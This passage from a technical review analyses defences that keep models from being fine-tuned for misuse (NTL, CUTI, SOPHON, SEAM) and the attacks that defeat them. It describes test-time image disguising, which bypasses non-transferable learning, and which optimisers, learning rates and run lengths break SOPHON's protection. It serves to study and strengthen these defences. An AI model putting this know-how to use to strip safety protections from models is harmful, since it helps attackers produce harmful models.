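The breakdown during fine-tuning should not count as resistance, because attackers without labels restored CUTI to 63.8% and NTL to 52.8%, and an attacker with labels could do the same by ignoring them. The breakdown probably came more from how the benchmark ran the fine-tuning than from anything the networks had lost. CUTI and NTL both produce extreme scores on blocked images, which could easily make training unstable. A more careful attacker might avoid this by taking smaller steps.

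SOPHON's accuracy recovered the most, to 72.9%, which is surprising because it is the only one of the five methods that trains against simulated fine-tuning. Before restoration, this version's permitted accuracy was almost 19 points below an ordinary network's, and it already classified a quarter of the blocked images correctly. The benchmark limited every method to 50 passes of training, although SOPHON needs an extremely high number, according to the benchmark paper. The result shows that SOPHON is hard to train on this pair of datasets, but it is a poor guide to how the method performs when training succeeds.

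Unlabelled attacks succeeded against NTL, although Wang and colleagues had expected in 2021 that source-free adaptation would be ineffective. Results varied by defence and method. CUPI stayed near 11% or 12% under five of the six methods, and only PLUE succeeded against it. PLUE was also the most successful method against NTL and CUTI. Against H-NTL it reached only 20.1%, but two other methods exceeded 40%. Because an attacker can try all six methods, a defence protects the owner only as well as it resists the most effective one.

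### Queries alone

An owner might respond by keeping the weights on a server and selling access, which makes fine-tuning impossible. The benchmark left open whether someone who can't retrain an NTL model could still get around the block. *Jailbreaking the Non-Transferable Barrier via Test-Time Data Disguising* (Xiang, Hong and colleagues, 2025), by the same three researchers and two colleagues, soon showed that they could. The attack changes the images and leaves the network alone. The attacker sees only the scores the model returns for each class, and has 1% of the permitted data and a set of unlabelled blocked images.

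The attack alters blocked images to look permitted, a kind of disguise that the developers of H-NTL had warned of. Xiang and colleagues train one network to redraw blocked images and another to distinguish the results from real permitted ones. Without a further constraint, the first network could turn a truck into a convincing picture of a cat. They therefore add a network that has to reconstruct the original image from the disguised one, which is possible only if the disguise preserves what was in the picture. They also train the same networks to translate permitted images into blocked ones.

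The disguise recovered little accuracy without these constraints. With CIFAR-10 permitted and STL-10 blocked, the disguise alone raised CUTI's accuracy on blocked images from 9.0% to 14.9%. Adding the reconstruction raised it to 49.2%, and training in both directions raised it to 64.7%.

Xiang and colleagues compared the full method with TransNTL, giving each attacker 1% of the permitted data. Each cell shows accuracy on the blocked data, first after TransNTL and then after disguising.

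| Permitted to blocked domain | NTL | CUTI |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 to STL-10 | 27.2% / 61.4% | 60.3% / 64.7% |
| STL-10 to CIFAR-10 | 37.7% / 39.8% | 55.9% / 43.5% |
| VisDA renderings to photographs | 11.1% / 21.7% | 33.5% / 25.4% |

Disguising did better in four of the six comparisons, although only TransNTL could change the weights. However, disguising had the blocked images to learn from, which TransNTL doesn't use. Halving the permitted data to 0.5% still gave 54.6% for NTL and 63.0% for CUTI in the first row. Xiang and colleagues attribute the weaker VisDA results to the bigger difference between renderings and photographs. They also point out that CIFAR-10 images are hard to disguise as STL-10 photographs because STL-10 has a higher resolution.

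CUTI's results are particularly discouraging because its training includes blocked images in the permitted domain's style. This evidently did not protect it against a disguise learned from real examples of both domains.

The method uses the model's replies to adjust the disguise so that the model is as confident on disguised images as on permitted ones and spreads its answers as evenly over the classes. On the first pair, this guidance added only two points to NTL's accuracy on blocked images, which reached 59.6% without it. An attacker can therefore prepare most of the disguise before querying the model, and an owner would gain little by hiding the scores or limiting the number of queries. Controlling access is not much help either, since Xiang and colleagues expect some attackers to be authorised users, who have both permitted data and a working account.

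Xiang and colleagues don't propose a fix. Making the weights harder to fine-tune wouldn't help, because the attack never changes them. The attack works only when the permitted and blocked domains share the same classes, so it can't make a classifier trained to recognise animals and vehicles identify faces.

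## SOPHON, 2024: training against simulated fine-tuning

Attackers with labelled images from the blocked domain can often undo non-transferable learning with ordinary fine-tuning. Deng and colleagues designed SOPHON to resist such fine-tuning, and named it after the supercomputer that aliens use to sabotage Earth's technology in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*.

SOPHON starts with a finished model and trains it further before release. Like MLAC, the method behind the self-destructing models of 2022, it fine-tunes copies of the model on blocked data and adjusts the original so that the copies perform poorly. Deng and colleagues applied this approach to much larger networks than the miniature language model in the MLAC experiments, and to an image generator.

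Unlike NTL, SOPHON doesn't need the permitted and blocked domains to share classes. In its main experiment, the permitted domain is ImageNette, ten easily recognised classes from ImageNet, and the blocked domain is CIFAR-10, which has ten different classes. Even an unprotected ImageNette classifier gets only 9.3% of CIFAR-10 right, which is no better than guessing. Low CIFAR-10 accuracy before fine-tuning therefore doesn't show that the defence works, so it has to be judged by how the model performs after fine-tuning.

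### Fifty steps of simulated attack

Deng and colleagues combine the defender's aims in a single objective:

$$\min_\theta\; -\,\mathbb{E}_{\phi}\, L_{\text{block}}\big(\phi(f_\theta)\big) + \mu\, L_{\text{perm}}(f_\theta)$$

Here $\mathbb{E}_\phi$ is an average over the fine-tuning procedures an attacker might use, and $\mu$ balances the suppression term against the retain term. No formula gives the result of fine-tuning in advance, so SOPHON estimates it by running the procedure. Training has 800 rounds, and each round has five steps:

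1. Sample a fine-tuning setting. The simulated attacker either keeps the model's last layer or replaces it with a random one. It uses one of five learning rates, from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-2}$, and one of five batch sizes (the number of images per update), from 50 to 250.
2. Copy the model and fine-tune every layer of the copy on blocked data for 50 updates, using an optimiser called Adam. After each update, measure the copy's error on a separate batch of blocked data.
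3. Do the same for the other sampled settings, and add up all the errors. The experiments used three GPUs with one setting on each, so the total covers 150 measurements.
4. Change the original weights to increase this total error.
5. Train the original model on a batch of permitted data in the ordinary way.

For the fourth step, SOPHON uses a first-order approximation that leaves out the second derivatives MLAC calculates. Let $S$ be a suppression loss, which is low when the model fails on the blocked domain, and let $\theta_{i,k}$ be the copy's weights after $k$ updates under setting $i$. The update is then roughly

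$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \alpha \sum_{i=1}^{3}\sum_{k=1}^{50} \gamma_{i,k}\,\nabla S(\theta_{i,k})$$

The numbers $\gamma_{i,k}$ set how much each measurement counts, and $\alpha$ is the learning rate. In practice, Adam rescales the step. The defender computes each gradient on a fine-tuned copy but applies it to the original weights.

This approximation assumes that if the starting weights move, every later copy moves by the same amount. Suppose fine-tuning takes a weight from 1.0 to 1.6. The approximation predicts that if the weight started at 0.9, fine-tuning would take it to 1.5. But fine-tuning might take the weight to 1.6 from either starting point, in which case the defender's change would achieve nothing. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that the approximation may make the algorithm less accurate.

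Even with the shortcut, the defender has to run 120,000 simulated fine-tuning updates. The attacks in the main experiment took 5,000.

Deng and colleagues chose 50 updates per simulated attack to approximate the point at which fine-tuning converges, but that number seems too low. In the main experiment, one pass over the data takes 250 updates, and an unprotected model reached only 42.8% accuracy after the first pass, compared with 84.8% after the twentieth. Fine-tuning may progress faster in the simulation, which uses a different optimiser, but the simulation probably covers only the beginning of a realistic attack.

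### Losses that training can push to the limit

The obvious way to make a classifier fail is to maximise its cross-entropy on blocked data. Deng and colleagues show why this goes wrong. A classifier gives each class a score, $z_i$, known as a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Let $p$ be the probability of the true class and $z$ its logit. Differentiating the formula gives $\partial p/\partial z = p(1-p)$, so the gradient of the cross-entropy is

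$$\frac{\partial(-\log p)}{\partial z} = -\frac{1}{p}\cdot p(1-p) = -(1-p)$$

In ordinary training, $p$ rises towards 1 and the gradient shrinks towards 0, so the weights settle. When a defender maximises the same loss, $p$ falls towards 0 and the gradient grows towards its maximum size of 1, so training degrades the model more strongly as it gets worse. Deng and colleagues present five failed attempts in which the loss jumped abruptly, diverged or became undefined.

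NTL deals with this by capping the loss. SOPHON replaces it with a loss that the defender minimises, and whose lowest value corresponds to failure. One option is inverse cross-entropy, which penalises the probability given to the true class:

$$S = -\log(1-p), \qquad \frac{\partial S}{\partial z} = \frac{1}{1-p}\cdot p(1-p) = p$$

The gradient now fades as the model fails. The gradients on the other logits, $-p_i\,p/(1-p)$, fade with it.

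The other option for classifiers penalises any departure from equal probabilities. With $C$ classes, it is

$$S = -\frac{1}{C}\sum_{i=1}^{C}\log(C\,p_i), \qquad \frac{\partial S}{\partial z_i} = p_i - \frac{1}{C}$$

This is the KL divergence of the model's predictions from the uniform distribution (uniform-KL). Up to a constant, it equals the average of the cross-entropies for all $C$ possible labels. The cross-entropy for a given label has a gradient of $p_i - 1$ on that label's logit and $p_i$ on every other, and averaging over the labels gives $p_i - 1/C$.

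The table shows the size of the gradient on the true class's logit for a ten-class problem.

| Probability of the true class | Cross-entropy | Inverse cross-entropy | Uniform-KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.09 |

Maximising cross-entropy produces the smallest gradients when the model is good at the blocked task and the largest when it already performs badly, while inverse cross-entropy does the reverse. The uniform-KL gradient falls to zero when the model gives every class equal probability, and if the true class's probability drops below 0.1, the loss raises it again. Deng and colleagues used these two replacement losses more than 200 times and reported no instability.

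The replacements also suppress different things. Inverse cross-entropy needs labelled images and suppresses only the task those labels describe. Deng and colleagues give the example of a defender who wants a model to identify gender from faces but not race. Uniform-KL needs only the images, and they expect it to suppress every classification task on them. This is plausible, but the experiments never test two tasks on the same images, so they don't show how selective inverse cross-entropy is or how broadly uniform-KL works.

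A model can also minimise inverse cross-entropy while still telling cats from dogs. The loss penalises only the probability of the true class, so the model can confidently label every cat a dog and every dog a cat. Uniform-KL doesn't have this problem, because confident predictions of any kind raise the loss.

### From ImageNette to CIFAR-10

In the main experiment, SOPHON protects CAFormer, an image classifier with 53.9 million weights. The attacker makes twenty passes over CIFAR-10 with a learning rate of $10^{-4}$ and 200 images per update, using the Momentum optimiser, which steps along a running average of recent gradients. All figures are averages over five runs.

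Deng and colleagues say they split the CIFAR-10 training set in half between the defender and the attacker. However, 250 updates of 200 images make 50,000 images per pass, which is the whole training set. The attacker may therefore have had all of it, including the images used to build the defence.

The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 after twenty passes, except for the column on ImageNette, which gives accuracy on release.

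| Starting point | ImageNette, on release | All layers fine-tuned | New last layer, only that layer trained | New last layer, all layers fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 99.6% | 84.8% | 44.5% | 85.1% |
| NTL model | 90.2% | 84.4% | 56.2% | 86.7% |
| SOPHON model | 96.2% | 15.2% | 10.4% | 13.3% |
| Random weights | – | 62.7% | – | – |

NTL only delayed the attacker. When the attacker fine-tuned all layers, the NTL model reached 11.7% accuracy after one pass, compared with 42.8% for the original. It reached 72.5% after five passes and matched the original after twenty. When the attacker trained only a new last layer, the NTL model did better than the original, so training it to fail on CIFAR-10 images had apparently made its features more useful for recognising them. The comparison is a little unfair to NTL, which was designed for domains that share their classes.

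SOPHON kept the attacker close to guessing with all three strategies, and nearly 50 points below training from scratch.

Accuracy on the permitted domain fell by 3.4 percentage points. On the test set of 500 images, the model's errors rose from 2 to 19. This might matter to an owner who chose the original model for its near-perfect accuracy.

### Other datasets and networks

Deng and colleagues repeated the CAFormer experiment with four more blocked datasets: STL-10, the digit datasets MNIST and SVHN, and CINIC-10, which extends CIFAR-10 with shrunken ImageNet pictures. The blocked accuracies below were again measured after twenty passes of fine-tuning all layers.

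| Blocked dataset | From scratch | Original, fine-tuned | SOPHON, fine-tuned | ImageNette accuracy of SOPHON model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 62.7% | 84.9% | 14.3% | 96.2% |
| CINIC-10 | 51.3% | 74.4% | 8.8% | 97.6% |
| STL-10 | 46.3% | 71.7% | 11.0% | 97.4% |
| MNIST | 98.4% | 99.0% | 11.8% | 97.6% |
| SVHN | 84.8% | 93.2% | 19.6% | 97.8% |

The model learned nothing from SVHN, although its 19.6% accuracy looks like the weakest result. Accuracy was exactly 19.6% after one, five, ten, fifteen and twenty passes, with no variation between runs. Ones make up 19.6% of SVHN's test images, so the model was almost certainly stuck labelling every digit a one. The same explanation fits MNIST, where ones make up 11.35% of the test set and accuracy stayed at 11.3% for the first fifteen passes.

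MNIST is also a poor test of the defence, because a network trained from scratch reaches 98.4% accuracy on it, so blocking the pre-trained model barely hinders an attacker. The photographic datasets are more informative because pre-training raises accuracy by more than 20 points on each of them.

The same consideration matters when comparing networks. CIFAR-10 is the blocked domain throughout the next table. ResNet-50, ResNet-34 and ResNet-18 share a design but differ in their number of layers, and VGG is an older design.

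| Network | Weights | ImageNette, before and after SOPHON | From scratch | Original, fine-tuned | SOPHON, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAFormer | 53.9 million | 99.6%, 96.2% | 62.7% | 84.9% | 12.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 23.5 million | 99.2%, 95.6% | 61.5% | 70.9% | 16.7% |
| ResNet-34 | 21.3 million | 99.0%, 94.8% | 70.0% | 73.4% | 11.9% |
| ResNet-18 | 11.2 million | 98.6%, 95.0% | 72.1% | 71.5% | 12.0% |
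| VGG | 9.6 million | 95.4%, 91.2% | 78.8% | 84.6% | 18.0% |

No protected network rose above 18%. But an attacker had nothing to gain from the pre-trained ResNet-18, since a new one did slightly better, and pre-training gave ResNet-34 an advantage of only 3.4 points. SOPHON makes these networks hard to train, but it deprives the attacker of a large benefit only with CAFormer.

Deng and colleagues suggest that larger models may be better able to meet both of the defender's objectives, because permitted accuracy after protection roughly increases with the number of weights. But the models rank in much the same order before protection. The loss of permitted accuracy varies little, from 3.4 points for CAFormer to 4.2 for ResNet-34 and VGG, and this small difference is weak support for extrapolating to much larger models.

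### Blocking an image generator

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images. During training, it receives an image mixed with random noise $\epsilon$ and predicts the noise as $\hat\epsilon$. The usual loss is the mean squared error between $\hat\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$. To generate an image, the model starts with pure noise and removes a little at a time.

Maximising this error has the same problem as maximising cross-entropy. The gradient for each predicted value is $2(\hat\epsilon - \epsilon)$, which grows as the prediction gets worse. If the true value is 1, the gradient has size 2 when the model predicts 0 and size 20 when it predicts −9. Deng and colleagues again saw undefined values and sudden jumps.

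Their replacement is the denial-of-service loss, which trains the model to predict no noise at all:

$$S = \lVert\hat\epsilon\rVert^2, \qquad \frac{\partial S}{\partial \hat\epsilon} = 2\hat\epsilon$$

The gradient vanishes as the prediction approaches zero. A model that always predicts zero removes nothing, so the picture stays noisy.

Deng and colleagues trained a diffusion model on CIFAR-100 and made it resist fine-tuning on CelebA, a set of about 200,000 celebrity photographs, to keep people from using it to make fake faces. The table shows the model's error in predicting noise, so high numbers on CelebA are good for the defender.

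| Starting point | CIFAR-100, on release | CelebA, on release | CelebA, after 1 pass | CelebA, after 15 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.478 | 0.477 | 0.457 | 0.445 |
| SOPHON model | 0.500 | 0.990 | 0.913 | 0.750 |
| Random weights | – | – | 0.614 | 0.483 |

The protected model's error of 0.990 is what the denial-of-service loss should produce, since the noise has an average squared value of 1 and a model that predicts zero everywhere has an error of about 1. After twenty passes the error had fallen to 0.705, still far above the 0.479 from training a new model. In the published examples, the protected model can barely clean up a noisy face but still does well on CIFAR-100 pictures. Fine-tuning on FFHQ, a more varied set of faces, also left the protected model worse than a new one.

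This block was already weakening when the experiment stopped. The error fell by 0.045 between the fifteenth and twentieth passes, and Deng and colleagues don't report a longer run. The experiment also tests denoising more than face generation. Before any fine-tuning, the original model removed noise from CelebA pictures about as well as from CIFAR-100 pictures, although it had never trained on a face dataset. An attacker would care whether the fine-tuned model can produce convincing new faces, which the error measures only indirectly.

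### When the attacker keeps going

Besides the attack of twenty passes with Momentum, Deng and colleagues tried four other optimisers on the protected CAFormer. Accuracy was still rising with three of them, so they extended those attacks by thirty passes and got considerably different results.

| Optimiser | From scratch, 20 passes | Original, 20 passes | SOPHON, 20 passes | SOPHON, 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
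| Momentum | 62.2% | 85.0% | 10.6% | – |
| Nesterov | 62.6% | 84.9% | 10.4% | – |
| Adagrad | 64.2% | 84.6% | 22.2% | 49.8% |
| Adadelta | 64.4% | 87.3% | 56.4% | 78.8% |
| Adam | 63.5% | 89.9% | 50.2% | 75.6% |

With Adadelta, the attacker recovered about 63% of the advantage that pre-training offers over training from scratch, and with Adam about 46%. By Deng and colleagues' definition, this is a partial success.

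The runs behind the Adagrad average vary widely, with a standard deviation of 32.4 points, which is about what three runs near 76% and two runs stuck at 10% would produce. An attacker can try several times and keep the best model, so the average makes the defence look stronger than it would be in practice.

SOPHON did delay the attack. With Adam, the protected model was still at 10% after ten passes and had reached only 23.2% after fifteen. Deng and colleagues estimate that an attacker needs about ten times the effort, 40 to 50 passes instead of the three or four needed to train from scratch, for an improvement of 10 to 13 points. But a CAFormer trained from scratch levels off at around 65%, so an attacker who wants 78% from this network has good reason to keep fine-tuning the protected one. The unprotected model, fine-tuned with Adadelta, exceeded 80% in its first pass, so SOPHON made the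 attack about fifty times longer. On a dataset this small, though, fifty passes isn't much of a deterrent.

An attacker who can choose a different network has less to gain from fine-tuning the protected one. VGG, the smallest of the five networks, reached 78.8% on CIFAR-10 after twenty passes of training from scratch, the same accuracy that the protected CAFormer reached after fifty passes with Adadelta. This makes the defence look better in practice, but it also means that the from-scratch baseline depends on how hard the experimenter tries to find a good network.

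Deng and colleagues emphasise that resistance carries over to optimisers that SOPHON never simulated, but the results suggest that the length of the attack matters more than the choice of optimiser. SOPHON trained only against Adam, yet Adam was one of the optimisers that eventually broke the defence. The simulated attacks lasted 50 updates, while the Adam attack that broke the defence began to succeed between 2,500 and 3,750 updates. The objective may have rewarded only delay, as Tamirisa and colleagues found with MLAC.

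The three optimisers that made progress, Adagrad, Adadelta and Adam, adjust the step for each weight according to the size of its past gradients, so a weight can move a useful distance even when its gradients are tiny. Momentum and Nesterov take steps in proportion to the gradients. This pattern would make sense if the protected model sat on a nearly flat region of the blocked loss, where plain gradient steps hardly move it. If so, its supposed local optimum may be more like a plateau that an attacker can cross.

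A higher learning rate should also help, and there are signs that it did. With Momentum and a learning rate of $10^{-2}$, a hundred times the default, the protected model averaged 39.2% after twenty passes, with a standard deviation of 34.8 points, so some runs must have gone far above 39%. Deng and colleagues set this result aside because the rate is too high for fine-tuning in general. The original model was just as erratic, averaging 41.9%, which supports their objection but also means that SOPHON offered almost no extra protection at this setting.

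At the default learning rate, changing the batch size made little difference, and the protected model never exceeded 10%. With the smallest batches, it had not learned the task after 20,000 updates.

At the two lowest learning rates, $5\times10^{-6}$ and $10^{-5}$, the protected model's accuracy fell to about 1%. Deng and colleagues don't discuss this, but it is worrying if the figures are right. A model that didn't use the image would get about 10% of a balanced ten-class test right, so one that is wrong 99% of the time must be using information about the true class to avoid the right answer. Inverse cross-entropy would encourage this. The example settings for that loss in Deng and colleagues' published code match the paper's default learning rates, so inverse cross-entropy probably produced most of the classification results.

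An attacker could exploit such a model without long fine-tuning, perhaps by choosing the class with the lowest score instead of the highest. But in the main experiment, a new last layer trained on the protected model's features reached only 10.4% accuracy, so that version seems to have kept little usable information. Testing the lowest-scoring class directly would have taken little effort.

### Small images and predictable attackers

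The blocked datasets in the classification tests all contain small, simple images. ImageNette images are 64 pixels wide, and CIFAR-10 images are 32. SOPHON's weak results in the benchmark from *Toward Robust Non-Transferable Learning* also suggest that it may not be easy to apply to larger models and datasets.

Attackers would often use LoRA to fine-tune larger models. Deng and colleagues say that SOPHON remained effective in preliminary LoRA experiments on CAFormer, but they give no figures and call for more thorough tests. They also leave language models for future work.

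In the experiments, the defender and attacker always drew their data from the same dataset. A real defender would have to gather examples of the misuse and hope that the attacker's data resembled them. The experiments used both CIFAR-10 and CINIC-10, which have the same ten classes, so a harder test could have given one to the defender and the other to the attacker. Wang and colleagues, who developed private-mask pre-training, object to relying on examples of the misuse at all.

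The tests also don't cover fine-tuning by legitimate users. People download pre-trained models mainly to adapt them, but Deng and colleagues measure usefulness only by accuracy on the original task. A CAFormer that can't learn CIFAR-10 might also be unable to learn to identify garden birds or damaged cars, which would remove most of the reason to release it. Fine-tuning the protected model on a few harmless datasets would have shown whether SOPHON blocks one domain or makes the network hard to train on anything new.

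The reviewers who accepted the paper for the 2024 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy noted that it covers only some of the ways to fine-tune a model. Later research by Li and colleagues supports this concern. When they varied the attacks on four other defences, the protected model often relearned the harmful ability nearly as well as an unprotected one. SOPHON may be less vulnerable because it trained against attackers with varied learning rates and batch sizes, but they all used the same optimiser and stopped after 50 updates.

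## SEAM, 2025: language models that lose general ability under harmful fine-tuning

MLAC and SOPHON both try to keep an attacker's copy of a model from learning the restricted task, but their protection can wear off when a real attack runs longer than the simulated ones. In *Self-Destructive Language Models*, Wang and colleagues describe a similar weakness in defences for language models. Most of these defences make harmful fine-tuning harder, but following the gradient on harmful data still lowers the harmful loss, so an attacker can succeed with a higher learning rate or more examples.

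SEAM makes the training steps that teach a model harmful answers also damage everything else it can do, so it doesn't need to stop the attacker from making progress. This is enough because, as Zloczower and colleagues point out, a successful attack has to produce a model that is both harmful and capable. For example, a fraudster who wants convincing scam emails can't use a model that is unable to write a sentence.

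SEAM trains a finished chat model for another 500 steps. The defender needs harmful questions with harmful answers, and Wang and colleagues took 4,000 of these from BeaverTails, a dataset covering 14 categories of harm. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote refusals to the same questions. The defender also needs harmless material, for which they used 4,000 examples from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions and answers.

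### Three loss terms

Let $L_h$ be the model's loss on the harmful answers and $L_b$ its loss on the harmless ones, with gradients $g_h$ and $g_b$. SEAM minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{unlearn}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{refuse}} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{oppose}}$$

with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.01$.

The opposition term is the new idea. It is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients:

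$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{oppose}} = \cos(g_h, g_b) = \frac{g_h \cdot g_b}{\lVert g_h\rVert\,\lVert g_b\rVert}$$

The cosine is 1 when the gradients point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. In an ordinary model the gradients would probably agree somewhat, because harmful and harmless answers are both fluent English and learning to write one helps with the other. SEAM trains the model until the two gradients conflict, which makes the cosine negative.

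The unlearning term is $-L_h$, so minimising it makes the model worse at producing the harmful answers. Wang and colleagues include it because a short attack might not damage the model enough. If the harmful loss starts high, the attacker needs more training steps, and each extra step further damages the rest of the model. They apply the term layer by layer, as in RepNoise, an earlier defence that pushes a model's internal activations for harmful answers towards random noise.

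Maximising a loss can make it grow without limit, a problem that arose with both NTL and SOPHON. NTL caps the loss, SOPHON substitutes a different one, and SEAM takes its logarithm. The gradient of $-\log L_h$ is $-\nabla L_h / L_h$, so the logarithm halves the gradient when the loss is 2 and divides it by 50 when the loss is 50. The gradient is scaled down more as the model gets worse, but never to zero.

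The refusal term is the ordinary training loss on GPT-4o's refusals, and it serves as the retain term. This is unusual because a retain term is normally computed on permitted data. Nothing in SEAM's objective directly rewards the model for answering Alpaca's questions well, and Alpaca affects training only through the direction of $g_b$. Wang and colleagues say they use refusals because some models don't refuse reliably to begin with and the refusals teach them to, and because refusals preserved general ability better than harmless data did in their tests. They attribute that result to the contrast between refusing a question and unlearning its harmful answer.

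### Why a harmful step does general damage

An attacker who takes one small step of size $\eta$ down the harmful gradient moves the weights from $\theta$ to $\theta - \eta g_h$. To first order, a function changes by its gradient multiplied by the movement, so the harmless loss becomes

$$L_b(\theta - \eta g_h) \approx L_b(\theta) - \eta\, g_b \cdot g_h = L_b(\theta) - \eta \cos(g_h, g_b)\,\lVert g_h\rVert\,\lVert g_b\rVert$$

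If the cosine is −0.8, the two minus signs cancel and the harmless loss rises by $0.8\,\eta\,\lVert g_h\rVert\,\lVert g_b\rVert$.

For example, a model with two weights might have gradients $g_h = (5, 0)$ and $g_b = (-1.6, 1.2)$, which have lengths 5 and 2. Their dot product is −8, so the cosine is $-8/10 = -0.8$. With $\eta = 0.01$, the step lowers the harmful loss by $0.01 \times 25 = 0.25$ and raises the harmless loss by 0.08. If the cosine were 0.3, the same step would lower the harmless loss by 0.03, so the attacker would also slightly improve the model on harmless data.

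The cosine is symmetric, so a legitimate user who fine-tunes on harmless data raises the loss on harmful data. In the example, a step of the same size down $g_b$ would raise that loss by 0.08. In principle, then, SEAM can resist harmful training without becoming less tolerant of harmless training.

But the calculation covers only a single small step from the released weights. MLAC and SOPHON simulate attacks and measure what happens along the way, whereas SEAM evaluates only the starting point, and its objective doesn't control the cosine fifty steps later. The cosine also doesn't depend on the lengths of the gradients. A well-trained model may have a short $g_b$, and then each step does little damage even if the gradients point in opposite directions. And an attacker who uses AdamW, a variant of the Adam optimiser, doesn't step exactly along $g_h$, because AdamW rescales each weight's update.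 Only experiments can show whether the damage accumulates over a whole attack.

Wang and colleagues checked that SEAM training makes harmful and harmless gradients oppose each other. The cosine between them fell sharply at around step 250 of training and then levelled off. They also plotted gradients from 100 harmful and 100 harmless batches on a plane. The two groups overlapped in the undefended model but were more than 90 degrees apart in the SEAM model. The plot is weaker evidence than it looks, because the plane omits the direction in which the gradients vary most. Harmful and harmless gradients differ along that direction in every model, defended or not, so the plotted angle is not the one in the formula.

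### Estimating the gradient of a gradient

To lower the cosine, training has to know how $g_h$ and $g_b$ turn as the weights change, which depends on second derivatives. The Hessian of a model with 7 billion weights would have about 49 quintillion entries, far too many to store. Let $c$ be the cosine, and let $\bar g_h$ and $\bar g_b$ be the two gradients scaled to length 1. The exact gradient of the opposition term is

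$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{oppose}} = \frac{H_h\,\delta_h}{\lVert g_h\rVert} + \frac{H_b\,\delta_b}{\lVert g_b\rVert}, \qquad \delta_h = \bar g_b - c\,\bar g_h, \quad \delta_b = \bar g_h - c\,\bar g_b$$

where $H_h$ and $H_b$ are the Hessians of the two losses. The vector $\delta_h$ is the harmless direction with any part that lies along the harmful direction taken out, and $\delta_b$ is the reverse.

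The formula needs only the products $H_h\delta_h$ and $H_b\delta_b$, and each product describes how a gradient changes when the weights move in a particular direction. Wang and colleagues therefore move the weights slightly in that direction, recalculate the gradient, and divide the change by the distance moved:

$$H_h\,\delta_h \approx \frac{g_h(\theta + \epsilon\,\delta_h) - g_h(\theta)}{\epsilon}$$

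The same calculation on harmless data gives the other product, so the opposition term requires four gradient calculations per training step and no Hessian. The paper's pseudocode pairs the two directions with the wrong datasets, so a correct implementation has to follow the equations instead.

Wang and colleagues also prove that the error is at most proportional to $\epsilon$, apart from much smaller terms. The error can be larger where the curvature of the loss changes quickly, and where the gradients are short, since the formula divides by their lengths. This limit shrinks as $\epsilon$ does, but when $\epsilon$ is very small, the two gradients are nearly identical, and subtracting them with limited numerical precision leaves mostly rounding error. Wang and colleagues chose $10^{-3}$ after experiments in which $10^{-6}$ and values of $10^{-2}$ or more either damaged the model before any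 attack or weakened the collapse.

The opposition term roughly triples the training time. Wang and colleagues measured SEAM as slightly slower than TAR, the successor to MLAC, and somewhat faster than RepNoise. A developer runs this training once, before release.

### How the tests score an attack

After each attack, Wang and colleagues measure harmfulness and general ability separately. To measure harmfulness, they ask the model questions from the BeaverTails test set and pass its replies to a classifier trained on the same dataset. The harmfulness score is the average of the classifier's ratings on a scale from 0 to 100. The classifier tends to react to agreeing words like "yes" and "sure", so they also have GPT-4o judge whether the replies contain anything harmful.

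The paper measures general ability with what it calls the zero-shot score, the average accuracy on four multiple-choice benchmarks: MMLU (academic subjects), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), HellaSwag (choosing the likeliest continuation of a passage) and ARC-easy (school science). Guessing gives about 25% on most of these, so a model that scores 26% has lost nearly all the ability they measure. Even the undefended model scores only 30.1% on TruthfulQA, so scores on that benchmark have little room to fall.

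The paper counts a model as compromised if its harmfulness score is above 10 and its benchmark average is above 30. Both thresholds are demanding for a defence, because an undefended model scores close to 80 for harmfulness after an attack, and a benchmark score of 31 is only slightly better than guessing. However, multiple-choice accuracy is a rough proxy for what an attacker wants. A damaged model could perhaps still write a usable scam email while failing school science questions.

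### The attack on Llama-2-7B

In the main test, the attacker fine-tunes all the weights of Llama-2-7B on 1,000 harmful examples, making one pass through the data in 250 steps of four examples each. The examples come from BeaverTails but exclude those used to build the defence. A separate test withheld whole categories of harm from the defender. The table gives averages over 20 trials at each of five learning rates.

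| Learning rate | Undefended: harmfulness | Undefended: benchmarks | SEAM: harmfulness | SEAM: harmfulness, judged by GPT-4o | SEAM: benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2\times10^{-5}$ | 47.3 | 51.7 | 2.6 | 0.0 | 47.9 |
| $5\times10^{-5}$ | 77.5 | 50.6 | 3.1 | 1.0 | 42.7 |
| $8\times10^{-5}$ | 80.4 | 49.7 | 5.5 | 2.0 | 39.3 |
| $1\times10^{-4}$ | 78.8 | 49.8 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 25.8 |
| $2\times10^{-4}$ | 79.5 | 50.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 26.6 |

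The attack made the undefended model harmful at every rate while barely reducing its general ability. The SEAM model's harmfulness never exceeded 5.5, and its benchmark average fell from about 51 before the attack to the level of guessing at the two highest rates. The results varied little between trials; the standard deviation of SEAM's benchmark average was at most 1.4 points.

Collapse explains only the last two rows. At the lowest rate, the SEAM model still scores 47.9 on the benchmarks, so the attacker has a working model that keeps refusing. The same is broadly true at the next two rates, although the model loses more ability. The published samples are consistent with this. After the attack at $5\times10^{-5}$, the model refused in coherent paragraphs to name poisons for an assassination. After the attack at $1\times10^{-4}$, it answered the same question with a long string of "to",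 "the", "and" and punctuation marks.

SEAM therefore combines two kinds of protection. Against a weak attack, it works like the defences that Zloczower and colleagues call anchoring, which keep the harmful loss high while the attacker tries to lower it. The model self-destructs only under a stronger attack.

The change between the two is abrupt. Raising the learning rate from $8\times10^{-5}$ to $1\times10^{-4}$ lowers the model's benchmark score by 13.5 points, more than the previous fourfold increase did. The first-order formula predicts damage in proportion to the learning rate, so some other effect must be involved by then, although benchmark accuracy needn't change smoothly with the loss either. The babble may help explain the jump. It consists of the most common words in English, which is roughly what a model would produce if it had kept only word frequencies. After unlearning, harmful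 answers have a very high loss, and predicting common words might be the quickest way for large steps to reduce it. The experiments don't test this explanation.
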